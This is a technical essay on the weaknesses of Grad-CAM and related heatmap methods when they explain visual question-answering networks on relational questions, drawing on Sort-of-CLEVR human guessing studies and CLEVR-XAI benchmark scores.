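The gradient at each position is the weight there. $H^c_{ij}$ is therefore what position $(i,j)$ adds to the score, and the map sums to $y^c - b^c$. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for a feature map with their average, so its values no longer match these contributions.

The proof holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. If the network averages each feature map before that layer, then CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same heatmap. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for any of these methods in networks with several fully connected layers, such as the classic VQA network and the Relation Network, which has four such layers in $g$ and three in $f$. HiResCAM still solves the two-cube problem in these networks, but nobody has proved that its map correctly explains the score.

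People sometimes prefer a less faithful heatmap. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 combinations of photograph and category, all from a classifier that meets the conditions of the proof. For most categories, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of judgements favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM probably looks better because averaging spreads the highlight over more of the object than the classifier used. The same effect can mislead people about what a network used. On chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had found lung abnormalities by using the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

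*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a more direct test, using a classifier that receives no information from the lower part of the image. Grad-CAM and most related methods, though not HiResCAM, still highlighted objects there. This looks like the two-cube problem again. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight based on the visible part of the image, then applies the same weight to the hidden part.

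*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) replaces Grad-CAM's average of the gradients with an approximation that keeps some of their variation across the image, though its conclusions cover only image classifiers.

### Grad-CAM++ and LIFT-CAM

Two other well-known variants keep one weight per feature map and try to choose it better. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) wanted to fix heatmaps that show only some of the dogs in a photograph of several. They blame the average, which is small for any feature that covers few cells. In their illustration, three feature maps of 80 cells have a gradient of 1 at 15, 4 and 2 cells. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so whatever the last two maps detect almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

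$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

The factors $\alpha^{kc}_{ij}$ come from second and third derivatives and should compensate for differences in area. Darkening everything in photographs outside the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM++ lowered an image classifier's confidence by 36.84% on average, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM.

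The factors seem to have little to do with this improvement. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) calculated them for 10,000 photographs and found that they are nearly always close to 1/2. A version of Grad-CAM that only sets negative gradients to zero performed almost as well. The improvement also isn't universal. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a hand-sign classifier lost an average of 97.40% of its confidence when given only the regions that Grad-CAM++ highlighted, compared with 53.71% for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper but left out parts of the hand that the classifier used.

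When the two cubes have gradients of 1 and −1, Grad-CAM++ ignores the −1, so the map is no longer blank. But both cubes still share a single weight and get the same value, even though one of them counts against the answer.

LIFT-CAM, which Jung and Oh (2021) introduced in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, is more relevant here because they tested it on VQA. They treat each feature map as either present or absent. The ideal weight for a map is then its SHAP value, the average change in the answer score when the map is added, taken over all the orders in which the maps can be added. Calculating this exactly would take far too long, so LIFT-CAM estimates it in a single backward pass.

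Jung and Oh compared LIFT-CAM with Grad-CAM on a classic VQA network and the full validation set of a standard VQA dataset. Keeping mainly the highlighted regions lowered the probability of the answer by 14.14% on average with LIFT-CAM and 16.71% with Grad-CAM. Fading those regions out lowered it by 9.58% with LIFT-CAM and 9.09% with Grad-CAM. LIFT-CAM was slightly better on both measures. Fading out the highlighted regions may have had such a small effect because these networks can answer many questions from the wording alone. LIFT-CAM gives each feature map one weight, so it improves the choice between maps but cannot separate two cubes in the same map.

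### The same heatmap for a product and a sum

Even a heatmap that located objects perfectly would not show whether two objects matter together or separately. Suppose a scene contains a pink square and a green circle. One feature map is 1 at the pink square and 0 elsewhere, and another is 1 at the green circle and 0 elsewhere. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sums of the two maps over all positions, so $a = b = 1$.

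One network gives an answer the score $a \times b$, which needs both objects, while another gives it the score $a + b$, in which each object adds its own support. For the product, the gradient is $b = 1$ at every cell of the first feature map and $a = 1$ at every cell of the second. For the sum, all the gradients are also 1. Grad-CAM therefore gives both feature maps a weight of 1 and produces the same heatmap for both networks.

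| | Score $a \times b$ | Score $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both objects present | 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM's value at each object | 1 | 1 |
| Score after removing one object | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed second derivative | 1 | 0 |

Removing one object lowers the product from 1 to 0, but lowers the sum only from 2 to 1. The product contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one region on the answer score depends on what is in another region. Lerman and colleagues measure interactions with the mixed second derivative, which captures how the gradient for one object changes as the other object changes. For the product, $\partial y/\partial a = b$, and differentiating again with respect to $b$ gives 1. For the sum, $\partial y/\partial a = 1$ whatever $b$ is, so the mixed second derivative is 0.

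A map of first derivatives never contains this number. The value of $b$ does enter the gradient for the pink square, but a viewer who sees a 1 in the heatmap can't tell whether it came from $b$ or from a constant. Comparing this heatmap with a second one, made after removing the green circle, would reveal the interaction. The sum still gives 1 at the pink square, but the product gives a blank map because the weight of the first feature map is now zero.

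The variants do no better on this example. HiResCAM also gives 1 at each object for both networks. These values add up to 2, which is the score for the sum but twice the score for the product, so for the product the map no longer divides the score among the places. Exact SHAP values would be 0.5 for each feature map in the product and 1 in the sum, but the usual rescaling of colours removes that difference. Grad-CAM++ uses higher derivatives, but takes all of them with respect to one cell at a time. Lerma and Lucas redo its derivation and find that Grad-CAM++ leaves out mixed derivatives that should appear in it. Taylor-CAM, by Lerman and colleagues, uses mixed derivatives and scores pairs of regions instead of single ones.

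The pink-square question depends on this kind of interaction. A circle in one corner supports the answer "circle" only if the pink square is far away. If the pink square moves next to the circle, the circle's effect on the score should change even though the circle itself has not.

### How many questions fit one heatmap

Each scene that Lerman and colleagues used has six objects, any of which can be the object of interest. A question asks which shape is closest to that object, which is furthest from it, or how many objects have the same shape. With three questions for each of six objects, a heatmap leaves 18 questions open.

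Suppose a heatmap highlights exactly two objects, a pink square and a green square. Either could be the object of interest, and any of the three types of question could connect them, so up to six of the 18 questions fit the heatmap.

The layout of the scene then rules out some of these questions. The green square cannot be both the closest shape to the pink square and the furthest from it, so at most one question about distance remains for each object of interest. The counting questions remain only if there are no other squares, since a good heatmap would have to highlight those too. This leaves at most four questions. If the second object were a circle, both counting questions would be ruled out and at most two questions would remain.

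Those last two questions can be hard to tell apart. If a pink square and a green circle are each other's nearest neighbours, the same heatmap fits "Which shape is closest to the pink square?" and "Which shape is closest to the green circle?" The answer would distinguish them, because it is "circle" for the first question and "square" for the second. If both shapes were squares, the answer would be "square" either way and wouldn't help. Nothing in a Grad-CAM heatmap marks the object of interest. Lerman and colleagues observe that the object of interest gets the same importance as the objects in the answer. If one object were warmer, this would reflect the size of its features and weights, not its role in the question.

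This assumes that the heatmap highlights the right pair of objects, but it may not, even when the network answers correctly. Lerman and colleagues describe a question about the colour of the circle furthest from the pink square, in a scene where the two furthest circles are both blue. If the furthest circle were changed into a square, the answer would still be blue. A method that measures importance by the effect on the answer may therefore miss the relation, and they note that this applies to both Taylor-CAM and Grad-CAM.

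### What the ReLU hides

A comparison involves evidence against an answer as well as for it. For example, the shape furthest from the pink square might be a circle, with another square almost as far away. The weighted sum for "circle" might then be 2 at the circle, −1.5 at the other square and 0 on the empty background. The ReLU makes the other square look just like the background, as it did with the leaves in the hydrant example, so the viewer cannot see that the decision was close.

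Selvaraju and colleagues had a good reason to discard negative values with a ReLU. When they used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects in photographs, leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. But finding one object is a different task from explaining a choice between several. For a relational question, it makes sense to also look at the map with the gradients' signs reversed, which here would show 1.5 at the rival square and zero at the circle.

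This second map recovers only part of what is missing. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps at each location before applying the ReLU, so support and opposition can cancel out within a single object. If an object's shape contributes 3 and its colour −3, the object is cold in both maps.

### "No" answers and counting

A different problem arises when the answer to "Is there a cube behind the cylinder?" is "no", because the evidence is the absence of a cube. A feature map that responds to cubes has the value 0 behind the cylinder. The gradient there may be strongly negative, since a cube in that spot would lower the score for "no", but Grad-CAM multiplies the map's weight by the feature value, so the result is zero. HiResCAM also gives zero. The empty area can become warm only if another feature map is active there.

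The early VQA examples show how hard such heatmaps are to interpret. Two networks wrongly answered "no" to "Is the person riding the waves?", and Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the mistake to the networks' focus on the person rather than the waves. This may be right, but a heatmap on the person would fit "yes" just as well. The answer to "Is this a whole orange?" was also "no", and the heatmap covered the area around the orange.

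It is unclear what a correct heatmap for the answer "no" would look like. To mark relevant objects in CLEVR images, Arras and colleagues go backwards through the steps of the question until they reach one that returned at least one object. If the question is whether there is a cube behind the cylinder, and there are only spheres behind it, the spheres and the cylinder count as relevant. This is a sensible convention, but a network could answer the question without treating the spheres differently from other objects.

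Grad-CAM can also produce odd heatmaps for counting questions. Suppose a network adds up its detections of squares to get a count $n$, and the score for the answer "3" is $-(n-3)^2$, which is highest when $n$ is 3. The derivative of this score is $-2(n-3)$, which is zero for an image with three squares, so the heatmap for the correct answer is blank. The score for the wrong answer "4" is $-(n-4)^2$, whose derivative for the same image is $-2(3-4) = 2$, so the heatmap highlights all three squares. Real networks need not use this formula, but any score with a smooth peak at the correct count has a gradient of zero there.

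### Reading the heatmap next to the question

The count of 18 questions assumes that the viewer sees only the heatmap and the image. People who use Grad-CAM usually also know the question and the answer, which removes most of the ambiguity. If the question is "Which shape is furthest from the pink square?", the viewer can find the pink square and the furthest shape in the image, then check whether both are warm on the heatmap. Six objects form 15 possible pairs, so a heatmap that highlights the right pair narrows down which objects the network used.

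This reply is fair, and probably the best case for using Grad-CAM on relational questions. But it relies on the viewer to supply the relation. A network that adds up separate evidence from the pink square and the circle, without comparing distances, could produce the same heatmap as one that compares them. A surprising heatmap isn't conclusive either, because averaging can highlight an irrelevant object or hide a relevant one. A better test of whether the network uses distance is to move the pink square until the object furthest from it has the other shape, and see whether the answer changes.

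## The study that asked people to guess the question from the heatmap

If a heatmap fits many relational questions equally well, people who see only the heatmap should find it hard to name the right one. Lerman and colleagues tested this with ten people. They showed people the regions that an explanation method had ranked highest and asked them to guess what the network had been asked. With Grad-CAM, people did about as well as chance. They did much better with Taylor-CAM, Lerman and colleagues' new method. But the study was small and did not compare the methods on equal terms.

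### Sort-of-CLEVR and the network

Santoro and colleagues built Sort-of-CLEVR because CLEVR's questions are not sorted by how relational they are. The dataset has 10,000 images, each 75 × 75 pixels. Each image contains six objects with random shapes, and each object can be identified by its colour.

The non-relational questions ask what shape an object is, whether it is on the left or right, or whether it is at the top or bottom. The relational ones ask about the closest shape, the furthest shape or the number of objects with the same shape.

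The network receives each question as 11 binary digits, six for the colour of the object of interest and five for the type of question, so errors in parsing English cannot explain a wrong answer.

Santoro and colleagues found that a Relation Network answered more than 94% of both relational and non-relational questions correctly. When they replaced the Relation Network with fully connected layers, accuracy on relational questions levelled off at 63%. Accuracy on the questions about distance was 52.3%, hardly better than guessing, since the answer is always "square" or "circle".

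For their experiment, Lerman and colleagues used blue, purple, pink, yellow, orange and green objects. They trained a Relation Network with *relational-networks* (kimhc6028, 2017), a public implementation whose network is smaller than the one Santoro and colleagues used for this dataset. kimhc6028 reports 89% accuracy on relational questions, but an earlier version of Lerman and colleagues' paper lists a Relation Network with only 71% accuracy, so it is uncertain how accurate the network that produced the heatmaps was.

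This matters because a network can get many distance questions right without measuring any distances. Suppose it simply answers with the commoner shape among the five other objects. These split 5–0 in 1/16 of scenes, 4–1 in 5/16 and 3–2 in 10/16, and the strategy is right 100%, 80% and 60% of the time respectively. Overall it would be right in

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 1 + \tfrac{5}{16}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{10}{16}\times 0.6 \approx 69\%$$

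of cases. An accurate heatmap for such a network would spread its warmth over all five objects and give no hint of the question. A network with 89% accuracy must be doing something better than this most of the time, but perhaps not on every image.

### What the participants saw

The study compared Grad-CAM with two methods that detect interactions, Taylor-CAM and the older GLIDER. Lerman and colleagues took 15 random samples and showed participants the four top-ranked results for each. The participants had to use only these results to guess the object of interest and which of the three relational questions the network was answering.

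For Taylor-CAM, a result is a pair of boxes, each around one region of the image. For Grad-CAM, Lerman and colleagues never state whether participants saw boxes or heatmaps. Their description of the study refers to "interaction visuals" for every method, although Grad-CAM does not compute interactions. One illustration in the paper shows Grad-CAM's top result as a single box, while the appendix shows coloured heatmaps. If participants saw four boxes, the study tested a cut-down form of Grad-CAM rather than the full coloured overlay most users would see.

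Showing four results also favours a method that works with pairs. Lerman and colleagues describe a picture in which all four pairs include the pink square, each time with a nearby object. This repetition makes it easy to guess that the question was about the shape closest to the pink square. It is the main clue because the pairs have no direction. Taylor-CAM can measure each region's influence on the other separately, but Lerman and colleagues add the two measurements together for presentation.

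Each of Grad-CAM's four results marks a single region. The answer to a distance question directly involves only two objects, so the other two regions must either fall on the same objects again or mark something else. A viewer cannot tell which of the four regions belong together.

### How often people guessed right

Someone guessing at random would pick the right question one time in three and the right object of interest one time in six. The table shows how often people guessed the question correctly.

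| Question | Blind guessing | Grad-CAM | GLIDER | Taylor-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 33.3% | 44% | 38.9% | 76% |
| Furthest | 33.3% | 14% | 38.9% | 55% |
| Same shape | 33.3% | 30% | 23.8% | 48.3% |
| Average of the three | 33.3% | 29.3% | 33.9% | 59.8% |

The results for the object of interest depend on its colour.

| Object of interest | Blind guessing | Grad-CAM | GLIDER | Taylor-CAM |
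|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 16.7% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 40% |
| Pink | 16.7% | 30% | 10% | 46.7% |
| Blue | 16.7% | 10% | 22.2% | 40% |
| Purple | 16.7% | no samples | 15% | 10% |
| Orange | 16.7% | 3.3% | 10% | 15% |
| Yellow | 16.7% | 25% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Average of the colours tested | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

The averages, which are not in the paper, are safer to interpret than the separate rows because people may have favourite guesses. Someone who ignored the pictures and always guessed "closest" would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the other two, for an average of 33.3%. Any other way of guessing that ignores the pictures would give the same average. On average, Grad-CAM and GLIDER gave people almost no help with either task. Taylor-CAM clearly helped, although people still got the question wrong about four times in ten and the object of interest wrong about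 seven times in ten.

Lerman and colleagues report only percentages, but some of the counts can be worked out if all ten people guessed the question for all 15 samples, making ten guesses per sample. The only counts that then fit the Grad-CAM percentages are 22 out of 50 for "closest", 7 out of 50 for "furthest" and 15 out of 50 for "same shape". For Taylor-CAM they are, in the same order, 38 out of 50, 22 out of 40 and 29 out of 60. In total, people would have been right 44 times out of 150 with Grad-CAM and 89 times out of 150 with Taylor-CAM.

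Ten people looked at each picture, so one confusing picture could spoil ten guesses. Each of the Grad-CAM percentages for the question comes from just five pictures. The methods were also tested on different pictures. Only the Taylor-CAM batch had a purple object of interest, and judging by the counts, the mix of questions differed too. Some of the gap between the methods could be due to an easier batch. Lerman and colleagues report no significance test, and a useful one would have to allow for the small number of pictures.

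The GLIDER figures do not fit the same design. If each sample drew ten guesses, a score of 38.9% would require nine samples. Two of the three questions have this score, so they would need 18 samples between them, but there were only 15 in total. The earlier version of the paper gives the same results for Grad-CAM and Taylor-CAM but does not include GLIDER. Most likely Lerman and colleagues tested GLIDER later, with a different number of guesses and perhaps with different people.

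I would not read much into the colours, as a cautious reader might put it, because colour has no bearing on distance or shape.

The scores probably differ between colours because each is based on only a few pictures. Lerman and colleagues write that pink and yellow did much better than random guessing with Grad-CAM, but the 25% for yellow could be as few as five correct guesses out of 20, on two pictures. In the earlier version, which calls the pink objects red, they considered whether people were simply drawn to red, but rejected this because people guessed green and blue more often. The small number of pictures may also explain why Taylor-CAM scored below blind guessing for purple and orange.

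### Why "furthest" was so hard

Lerman and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM did poorly because it gives similar importance to the object of interest and the objects in the answer. Someone who cannot identify the object of interest will also struggle to identify the question.

Distance makes this worse. For example, an image might have a pink square in the bottom left corner, a green circle in the top right corner and a blue square just below the circle. If the question is "Which shape is furthest from the pink square?", the answer is the green circle, but the blue square is almost as far away, so Grad-CAM may rank it highly too. The viewer sees three marked objects, two of them close together, and may well guess that the question was about the shape closest to the green circle. Lerman and colleagues think this false impression of closeness explains why "furthest" had the lowest score. Questions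 about the closest shape are easier because two marked neighbours are a visible hint.

The explanation is plausible. If it is right, most of the wrong guesses on the "furthest" samples should have been "closest", but Lerman and colleagues do not report which wrong guesses people made. Without that information, it is hard to rule out that people generally preferred to guess "closest", which would raise the score for that question and lower the score for "furthest" whatever the pictures showed.

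Similar importance for all the relevant objects cannot fully explain the poor results either. Suppose a heatmap marked only the pink square and the green circle, and marked them equally. The large distance between them would suggest "furthest", and picking one of the two at random would give the right object of interest half the time. Participants did far worse, scoring 14% for the question and an average of 16.3% for the object. They must often have seen irrelevant regions highlighted as well as the relevant ones, or instead of them.

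### Scoring the highlighted objects without participants

A separate test measured how often each method found the relevant objects. For each type of question, Lerman and colleagues took 20 random images for which the network had answered correctly and marked the object of interest and the objects relevant to the answer. Taylor-CAM and GLIDER scored a hit if their top-ranked pair of boxes overlapped the marked pair. Grad-CAM scored a hit if its two top-ranked regions included the pair. The table converts the percentages in the paper to numbers of images.

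| Question | Grad-CAM | GLIDER | Taylor-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 7 of 20 (35%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Furthest | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Same shape | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Total | 25 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

Taylor-CAM has the best score in every row, but only its lead on "closest" is convincing. According to Fisher's exact test, if it and Grad-CAM were equally good, the 11-image gap on "closest" would arise by luck less than once in a thousand tries, and the four-image gap on "same shape" about one time in three. On "furthest", Taylor-CAM is ahead by one image.

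Grad-CAM does better here than in the guessing study. On the distance questions, it found the right pair of objects in 17 of 40 images, while picking two of the six objects at random would succeed one time in 15. So its rankings contain information about which objects matter. But they miss at least one object of the pair in the other 23 images, which fits the suspicion that participants often saw irrelevant regions. The rule is strict, however. If the two warmest regions both fall on the pink square and the third falls on the green circle, the heatmap counts as a miss, although a person looking at the whole heatmap would see both objects.

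The questions rank in opposite order on the two tests. Grad-CAM found the right pair most often for "furthest", where people guessed worst, and least often for "closest", where they guessed best. With so few images this could be chance, but we would also expect it if people rely on an impression of closeness, as Lerman and colleagues suggest, or prefer to guess "closest". In either case, how well people guess is a poor measure of whether Grad-CAM marked the right objects.

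The results for "same shape" are the hardest to interpret because the relevant objects usually do not form a pair. Only 5 of 32 scenes (about 16%) have exactly one other object with the same shape as the object of interest. In most of the rest, three or more objects share the shape, and a network has to check all six objects to be sure of the count. Lerman and colleagues do not explain how a single pair of boxes should match such a group.

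Finally, a perfect score may not be the right target. The network answered the questions about all 20 images correctly, but it may have answered some by luck or by a shortcut, such as choosing the more common shape. For those images, a method that marks the correct pair shows what the network should have used rather than what it did use.

### Guessing studies since 2021

Lerman and colleagues presented the final version of their work at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2021. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the guessing study for either Grad-CAM or Taylor-CAM.

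The most similar later experiment is in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026). It concerns networks that relate images to text, where a heatmap shows the image regions that match a prompt such as "dog". These heatmaps often highlight the wrong thing, such as a dog when the prompt is "cat". Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by removing the part of the network's representation of the prompt that it shares with related concepts.

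To test whether the correction helps people, the researchers recruited 200 participants from 21 countries and prepared 1,500 heatmaps from five methods, including Grad-CAM, with and without the correction. Every image contained at least two kinds of object. Participants did not know the prompt and chose between two objects in the image and "none of them". They identified the right object significantly more often with the correction (p < 0.001) and were more confident.

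The experiment is much larger than the one by Lerman and colleagues, and 98% of participants passed its attention check. It shows that a guessing study can detect differences between explanation methods. But Bilgiç and colleagues asked only about single objects, much as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they had workers name the category in a Guided Grad-CAM picture. A person can recognise that a heatmap is about the dog without learning how the dog relates to the horse.

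### Is it fair to hide the question?

People who use Grad-CAM on a VQA network normally know the question, and knowing it removes most of the heatmap's ambiguity. It therefore seems unfair to mark a heatmap down because people can't guess the question from it.

A method could also pass the test without explaining anything. Suppose a program ignored the network, read the question, drew a red ring around the pink square, and wrote "furthest" beside it. People could guess the question correctly, but the picture would be the same even if the network answered at random. Being able to guess the question from a picture is therefore not evidence that the picture faithfully shows how the network reached its answer.

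The opposite can also happen, as in another experiment by Lerman and colleagues. They trained a network to output "stop" if an image contained both a car, drawn as a rectangle, and a yield sign, drawn as a red triangle. Taylor-CAM often paired the sign with a car, as expected, but at other times it paired one car with the other cars. Lerman and colleagues concluded that the network had found another solution. Every object has a different colour, so if there are cars but none is red, the red object must be the yield sign. If so, the pairs of cars are a faithful explanation, but someone guessing the task from them would probably not think of yield signs.

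There is still a good reason to hide the question. Users don't know whether the network in effect answered the question they asked. It might, for example, treat "furthest" as "closest". Because there are only two shapes, it would still give the right answer about half the time, so a user who saw only the answer could easily miss the mistake. An explanation that showed which relation the network used would expose it. If people cannot tell a heatmap for "furthest" from one for "closest", they cannot use heatmaps to catch this kind of error, even when they know the question.

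A more direct test would show people the question and vary the network. Researchers could train one network normally and another with the meanings of "closest" and "furthest" swapped, choose images on which both answer correctly, and ask people to identify the faulty network from the heatmaps. This would measure whether heatmaps help people detect a faulty network, which users need to do, and a method could not pass by copying the question into the heatmap.

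Some studies do show people the question, though not specifically for relational questions. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), participants tried to answer a question about a scanned document from a heatmap and a box around the answer. They found the heatmap and box more informative when the model had located the evidence accurately. This tests whether the marked region contains the answer, which suits documents but would not reveal a confusion between "closest" and "furthest".

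A map may not help even when people know the question. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) describes a study in which people saw an image and a question and predicted whether a VQA model would answer correctly. They were right 57.18% of the time without an explanation and 56.87% with the model's attention map. People tended to expect a correct answer whenever the map covered a relevant part of the image, but the model often attended to the right place and still answered incorrectly.

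## Tests on synthetic images where the relevant objects are known

A study with human participants tests the viewer as well as the heatmap. To test the heatmap alone, researchers can build images where they know which objects matter, then measure how much of the heatmap falls on those objects.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark, by Arras and colleagues, tests explanations of a network that answers questions, many of them relational, about CLEVR scenes. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework), a benchmark that tests explanations of networks that classify simple images by a rule the researchers chose in advance.

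### Masks from the steps of a question

Arras and colleagues used the programs behind CLEVR questions to work out which objects matter for each answer. They generated 10,000 new images and rendered each scene a second time, with the lights off and each object in its own colour, to record which pixels belong to which object. For each question, they then built ground-truth masks containing the pixels of the objects that matter.

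The relevant object is easy to identify for the 39,761 simple questions. Each one asks for the shape, colour, size or material of a single object, such as a tiny cyan sphere, and the mask contains that object.

The 100,000 complex questions include spatial relations, comparisons and counting, and their programs have up to 24 steps. There is no single correct way to decide which objects matter for these questions, so each question has several masks. In one example, the program finds all the shiny objects in the scene, narrows them down by shape to a small brown sphere, and then finds the other objects of the same size. The four masks for this question, from strictest to loosest, are:

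- **Unique:** the objects that the program had to single out, here only the small brown sphere.
- **Unique First-non-empty:** the same, plus the last group of objects that the program found. This adds a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube, all small.
- **Union:** everything that any step returned. This adds a large purple cylinder, which is shiny but has the wrong shape and size.
- **All Objects:** every object in the scene, whatever the question.

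The sphere is the object of interest here, and the strictest mask leaves out everything the program compares it with. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the program singles out the cylinder and the cube, so the strictest mask contains both. None of the masks distinguishes the starting object from the one that holds the answer, so a heatmap can get a perfect score without showing the relation.

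### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Let $R_p$ be the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, and let $G$ be the mask, which contains $K$ pixels. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ warmest pixels in the image, it is the share of them that lie inside the mask:

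$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Suppose the relevant object covers 400 pixels and the heatmap's values add up to 1,000. If the values on the object add up to 90, the mass accuracy is 0.09. If 68 of the 400 pixels with the highest values are on the object, the rank accuracy is 0.17. Low values spread over a large background reduce the mass accuracy but not the rank accuracy, as long as the values on the object are higher.

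A heatmap can have high mass accuracy on a complex question, such as a relational one, without showing all the relevant objects. If it put all its heat on the cube and none on the cylinder, its mass accuracy would be a perfect 1, because the cube is inside the mask. Its rank accuracy would be only about one half if the two objects were the same size.

### Grad-CAM's scores

Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network on the original CLEVR data. It correctly answered 93.3% of the CLEVR test questions, 98.2% of the simple questions in the new benchmark, and 93.3% of the complex ones.

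The researchers scored heatmaps only for correct answers, because a network that answers wrongly may have used the wrong object. For example, when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and most of the heatmaps highlighted a small brown cylinder. All of them scored zero, although they had probably revealed the mistake. For the complex questions, the researchers also left out counting questions, which the network was worse at, and questions about whether something exists if the answer was "no".

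Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) performed best on nearly every measure. LRP passes the answer score back through the network, and each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The shares that reach the pixels make up the heatmap.

The table compares LRP and Grad-CAM with four other methods. Integrated Gradients sums gradients as the image changes in small steps from a plain image to the real one. "Gradient" is the gradient of the answer score with respect to each pixel. The scores for complex questions use the Unique mask.

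| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex, mass | Complex, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Grad-CAM had the lowest mass accuracy of any method in the study on both sets of questions. Its median rank accuracy on simple questions was 0.01, so for half of these questions almost none of the warmest pixels were on the relevant object. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, did much better, but no better than Guided Backpropagation alone, so Grad-CAM seems to have added nothing.

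The result was similar for questions about an object's colour, where Grad-CAM scored 0.09 for mass and LRP 0.87. Because colour is visible only on the object itself, these questions address the objection that the network found the answer somewhere outside the mask.

One relational question was about the material of a large purple cube behind a shiny brown cylinder. LRP put 0.92 of its mass on the relevant objects, and Grad-CAM put 0.13. For a question about a large object to the left of a purple ball, LRP put 0.97 on the relevant objects and Grad-CAM put 0.38. The researchers picked these examples automatically, by the network's confidence, and not to make Grad-CAM look bad.

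### How fair is the comparison with LRP?

Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the CLEVR-XAI paper, also helped to develop LRP. This is a reason to look closely at how the team set up the comparison, though it does not invalidate the results.

All the scores in the table are best cases, because the team chose the best settings for each method by using the masks, which an ordinary user would not have. The settings can change the scores a great deal. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 for mass when it started from a grey picture, but only 0.27 when it started from a black one. LRP performed very poorly when the team applied one of its standard rules in every layer. For Grad-CAM, the team tried three positions within the last convolutional block and reported the best.

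Mass accuracy gives the other methods a further advantage. Grad-CAM produces one value per pixel, while the others produce three, one for each colour channel. The team tried ten ways of combining the three and kept the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best way usually involved squaring the values, which exaggerates peaks. If an object pixel has a value of 3 and a background pixel has a value of 1, the object pixel has 75% of their combined mass, but 90% after squaring. The team did not square Grad-CAM's values. Doing so would not have changed its rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixels, and LRP is still far ahead on that measure, with 0.72 against 0.17.

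LRP also has a weakness that these scores do not measure. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, explain that two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different LRP heatmaps if their layers are arranged differently. This is a reason not to treat LRP's heatmaps as the truth about the network. Using CLEVR-XAI, they tested a remedy on a Relation Network by merging each layer that only rescales values into a neighbouring layer. This generally improved the explanations, though the effect depended on the measure of quality. Arras and colleagues had tried a similar merger and found no improvement. Pahde and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM in this experiment, so it does not change the conclusions about Grad-CAM.

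### What an uninformative heatmap would score

Grad-CAM's mass accuracy is higher on complex questions (0.15) than on simple ones (0.09). The sizes of the masks suggest that Grad-CAM doesn't explain complex questions better, and it would be surprising if it did.

The network receives images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 pixels. A uniform heatmap, with the same value at every pixel, would have a mass accuracy equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. The average mask for a simple question covers 428 pixels, so a uniform heatmap would score about 0.026. The average Unique mask for a complex question covers 837 pixels, because it contains two objects on average, which raises the score to about 0.051. The table gives the same calculation for the other masks.

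| Questions and mask | Even heatmap | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM divided by even heatmap | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, target object | 0.026 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| Simple, All Objects | 0.162 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Complex, Unique | 0.051 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 0.82 |
| Complex, Unique First-non-empty | 0.064 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| Complex, Union | 0.120 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Complex, All Objects | 0.162 | 0.34 | 2.1 | 0.96 |

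An even heatmap would score about twice as high on complex questions as on simple ones, while Grad-CAM's score rises by only two thirds. Larger masks are therefore enough to explain the increase, and relative to an even heatmap, Grad-CAM does slightly worse on complex questions than on simple ones. These figures are approximate because the mask sizes are averages over all questions, including those the researchers left out of the scoring.

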